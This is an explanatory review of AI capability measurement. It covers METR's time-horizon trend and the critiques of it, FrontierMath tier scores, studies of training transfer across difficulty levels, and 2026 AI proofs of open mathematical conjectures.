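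METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) also applied the method outside software, in areas that include self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, though the data for many of them were less robust. Nguyen and Fithian note that, for questions about videos, METR found only a weak link between the time humans take and model success, and doubted that a time horizon was a sound measure there.

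Even within software, the same proportional increase in human time can add very different amounts of difficulty for models. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line relationship with a flexible curve and found that difficulty hardly changed between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. A small gain in ability could therefore raise a model's horizon tenfold, from 3 minutes to 30, but another tenfold increase, to 5 hours, took a much larger gain. Their estimates predicted held-out results better than the straight-line version on all 12 of their measures. For some models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the new estimate fell outside METR's original margin of error.

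Long time horizons are hard to measure because data are scarce. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, and METR (2026) acknowledged in January that its suite had relatively few left. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the resulting estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that human completion times for the longest tasks are more often guesses. A March correction to METR's fitting method also lowered recent horizon estimates by up to 20%.

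ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined the human times. METR's averages leave out people who tried a task and failed, which makes tasks look shorter than they are. Allowing for the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same amount leaves their growth rate unchanged. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's stronger engineers tended to get the harder tasks, which could alter the growth rate as well as the horizons.

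### The November 2026 update and its critics

METR updated the chart on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The report's full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The suite now includes much longer tasks, but the times people need for them are estimates. Nguyen and Fithian had warned that the old relationship between human time and difficulty is not guaranteed to continue for longer tasks.

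The update also added tasks that a program can't grade. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A week-long time horizon on checkable tasks evidently doesn't mean that a model can do a week of research.

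*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work. For the same models at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. In a separate comparison for September 1, Naam extrapolates a horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading models. This is 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that OpenAI's horizon is about 12 minutes.

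Both sets of figures could be accurate for their own mix of tasks, so the striking gap between them doesn't show that METR measured its tasks badly. Naam derived the long horizons from Epoch AI's capabilities index instead of taking them from METR's measurements, which adds another uncertain step. The companies' tasks also come from everyday work, where instructions are vaguer and success is harder to define. The most likely cause of the gap, which Naam names, is that benchmarks a program can grade leave out most of the messy tasks. An employer would learn more from the companies' internal figures.

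### FrontierMath by tier

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's test of advanced mathematics, grades difficulty by expert tiers instead of working times. Our World in Data describes 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3, many of which could take a specialist hours or days, and 50 exceptionally difficult ones in Tier 4. A model can run Python code as it works and earns a point only for a correct final answer. All but 12 of the problems are private.

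The top tier clearly separated models until recently. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on it in early 2026. GPT-5.5 later reached about 75%. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on a revised Tier 4 and 87% on Tiers 1 to 3.

Weighted by the original problem counts, Fable 5's overall score is (300 × 87 + 50 × 88) / 350 = 87.1%. A model that matched it on the lower tiers but solved only 10% of Tier 4, the hardest problems, would score 76.0%, so a 78-point difference on Tier 4 would change the overall score by only 11 points.

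Separate tier scores are no longer very informative for Fable 5. Its Tier 4 score is based on about 50 problems and has a margin of error of about nine points, so that tier may be slightly harder for it than the others, but the difference is far smaller than it must have been for Opus 4.5. The experts ranked the problems by how hard they would be for mathematicians, and that ranking is apparently a poor predictor of which ones Fable 5 still gets wrong. Results for individual problems would show whether its failures have something else in common, such as long calculations or ambiguous wording.

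In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved the last FrontierMath Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI called the tier saturated, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. At least one model has therefore solved each problem at least once, but this doesn't mean that any one model can solve them all in a single run.

An earlier result shows how much those two claims can differ. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs of GPT-5 Pro on 48 problems. The model solved six problems (13%) in each run and eight different problems (17%) across both. It therefore solved only four problems twice, and failed one of its two attempts at half of the problems it "could solve".

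### Transfer between difficulty levels

Training experiments test more directly whether skill at one level of difficulty extends to another. Kordi and colleagues trained seven small language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one of ten difficulty bins at a time and tested them on the others. They compared each result with the same model's accuracy before training.

The gains shrank as the test bins got further in difficulty from the training bin. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the easiest tenth of the questions improved on other easy ones, but the benefit faded quickly in the harder half. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, training on the hardest questions made the model worse at easy ones. Training on grade-school mathematics problems transferred moderately well in Qwen models but hardly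 at all in Llama models.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) had found almost the opposite. It measured the share of the improvement from training on hard data that a model could also get from training on easy data. For example, if hard data raises accuracy on a hard test from 40% to 50% and easy data raises it to 48%, the share is 80%. For Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, the share was between 70% and 100% on all six of the paper's measures of hardness.

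Kordi and colleagues suggest that the earlier work measured hardness mostly by human standards and compared only two or three broad groups, so its "easy" and "hard" questions overlapped in difficulty for the models. That would explain much of the disagreement. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (2024), which used finer ratings too, also found that training helped most when the training and test problems were of similar difficulty. The newer study's small bins may also contribute to the disagreement. A tenth of the grade-school mathematics set is about 130 questions, which may teach a model little beyond the style of the answers.

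Kordi and colleagues also conclude that a good score on hard problems doesn't imply a good score on easy ones. Their experiments support this only for the *gain* from extra training. In their check, the Qwen3 models consistently did better on the easier bins, so a high score on these benchmarks' hard questions would normally come with a higher one on the easy questions. Exceptions seem to arise after narrow training, as when HRM, trained only on difficult Sudokus, failed on a puzzle with just one empty cell.

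Familiar problems are another exception. In a 2025 study from Google DeepMind, *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues rewrote well-known puzzles to make their answers trivial. A river-crossing puzzle, for example, becomes trivial if the boat can carry everyone at once. The models did well on the originals but often failed the trivial versions, which no measure of search or human time would have ranked as harder. They could solve problems with the same logic as the trivial versions but a different description, which suggests that they had recognised the famous puzzle and answered that one instead. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may be less prone to this.

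### Whether people and models find the same problems hard

Kordi and colleagues compared their estimates of how difficult questions are for models with human-centred measures such as school grade, answer length and number of reasoning steps, and found mostly weak correlations. The number of steps had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty on the grade-school problems but −0.08 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Longer answers tended to go with harder questions on MATH (0.56) but easier ones on MMLU-Pro (−0.28).

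On METR's tasks, by contrast, Nguyen and Fithian found that human time predicts difficulty for the models well. One likely reason is that the tasks range from a few seconds to about 30 hours, and almost any measure can separate a quick lookup from several days of programming. A set of school mathematics problems covers a much narrower range of difficulty, so other differences between the problems matter more. Likewise, among METR's tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, human time only weakly predicts which are hard for a model.

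Range is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found that human time was a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. School grade and answer length are also much cruder measures than recorded human time. A tester can reasonably use human time to sort software tasks into a few wide bands, but would need new evidence to do the same for other kinds of work.

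### AI proofs of open conjectures

In 2026 AI systems solved problems far harder than any on these scales. Scott Aaronson, in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), describes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released on October 6. The conjecture, open since 2002, implies that for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is NP-hard. OpenAI also published a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction, so the model can't simply have found the answer in its training data. OpenAI's models also proved that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory.

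Human solving time can't measure the difficulty of such a problem, because nobody had solved it before. Nobody would have predicted these proofs from scores on synthetic puzzles, where models lost track of Tower of Hanoi disks and missed edges in long lists, so failures of that kind don't set a ceiling on what AI can do. Part of the contrast arises because most of the puzzle results are from older models. The tasks also differ, since most of the puzzle tests required one long answer with no mistakes and no tools, while a mathematician, human or artificial, can abandon many bad ideas and needs only one that works.

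A single proof is poor evidence that the system that found it is reliable. A system with a 1% chance of proving a certain conjecture on each independent attempt would have about a 95% chance of at least one proof in 300 attempts. Lean can pick out the valid proof automatically, so the failed attempts use only computing time, and the announcement would be the same as if the system had succeeded on its first attempt. Laboratories also choose which conjectures to attempt and have little reason to publicise the ones their systems failed to prove.

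Measuring an AI system's success rate requires knowing how many problems it tried and how much computing it used. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduces a benchmark that fixes both in advance. The mathematician Thomas Bloom selected 68 significant problems of Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026, and an AI system must prove or disprove each one in Lean within a set budget. Because every failure counts, a score of ten would mean ten out of 68.

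Even that rate would apply only to work where a program can check for success. An engineer who asks for one design, or a manager who asks for one report, usually has no equivalent of Lean to discard bad attempts. About six weeks after the Unique Games proof, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.
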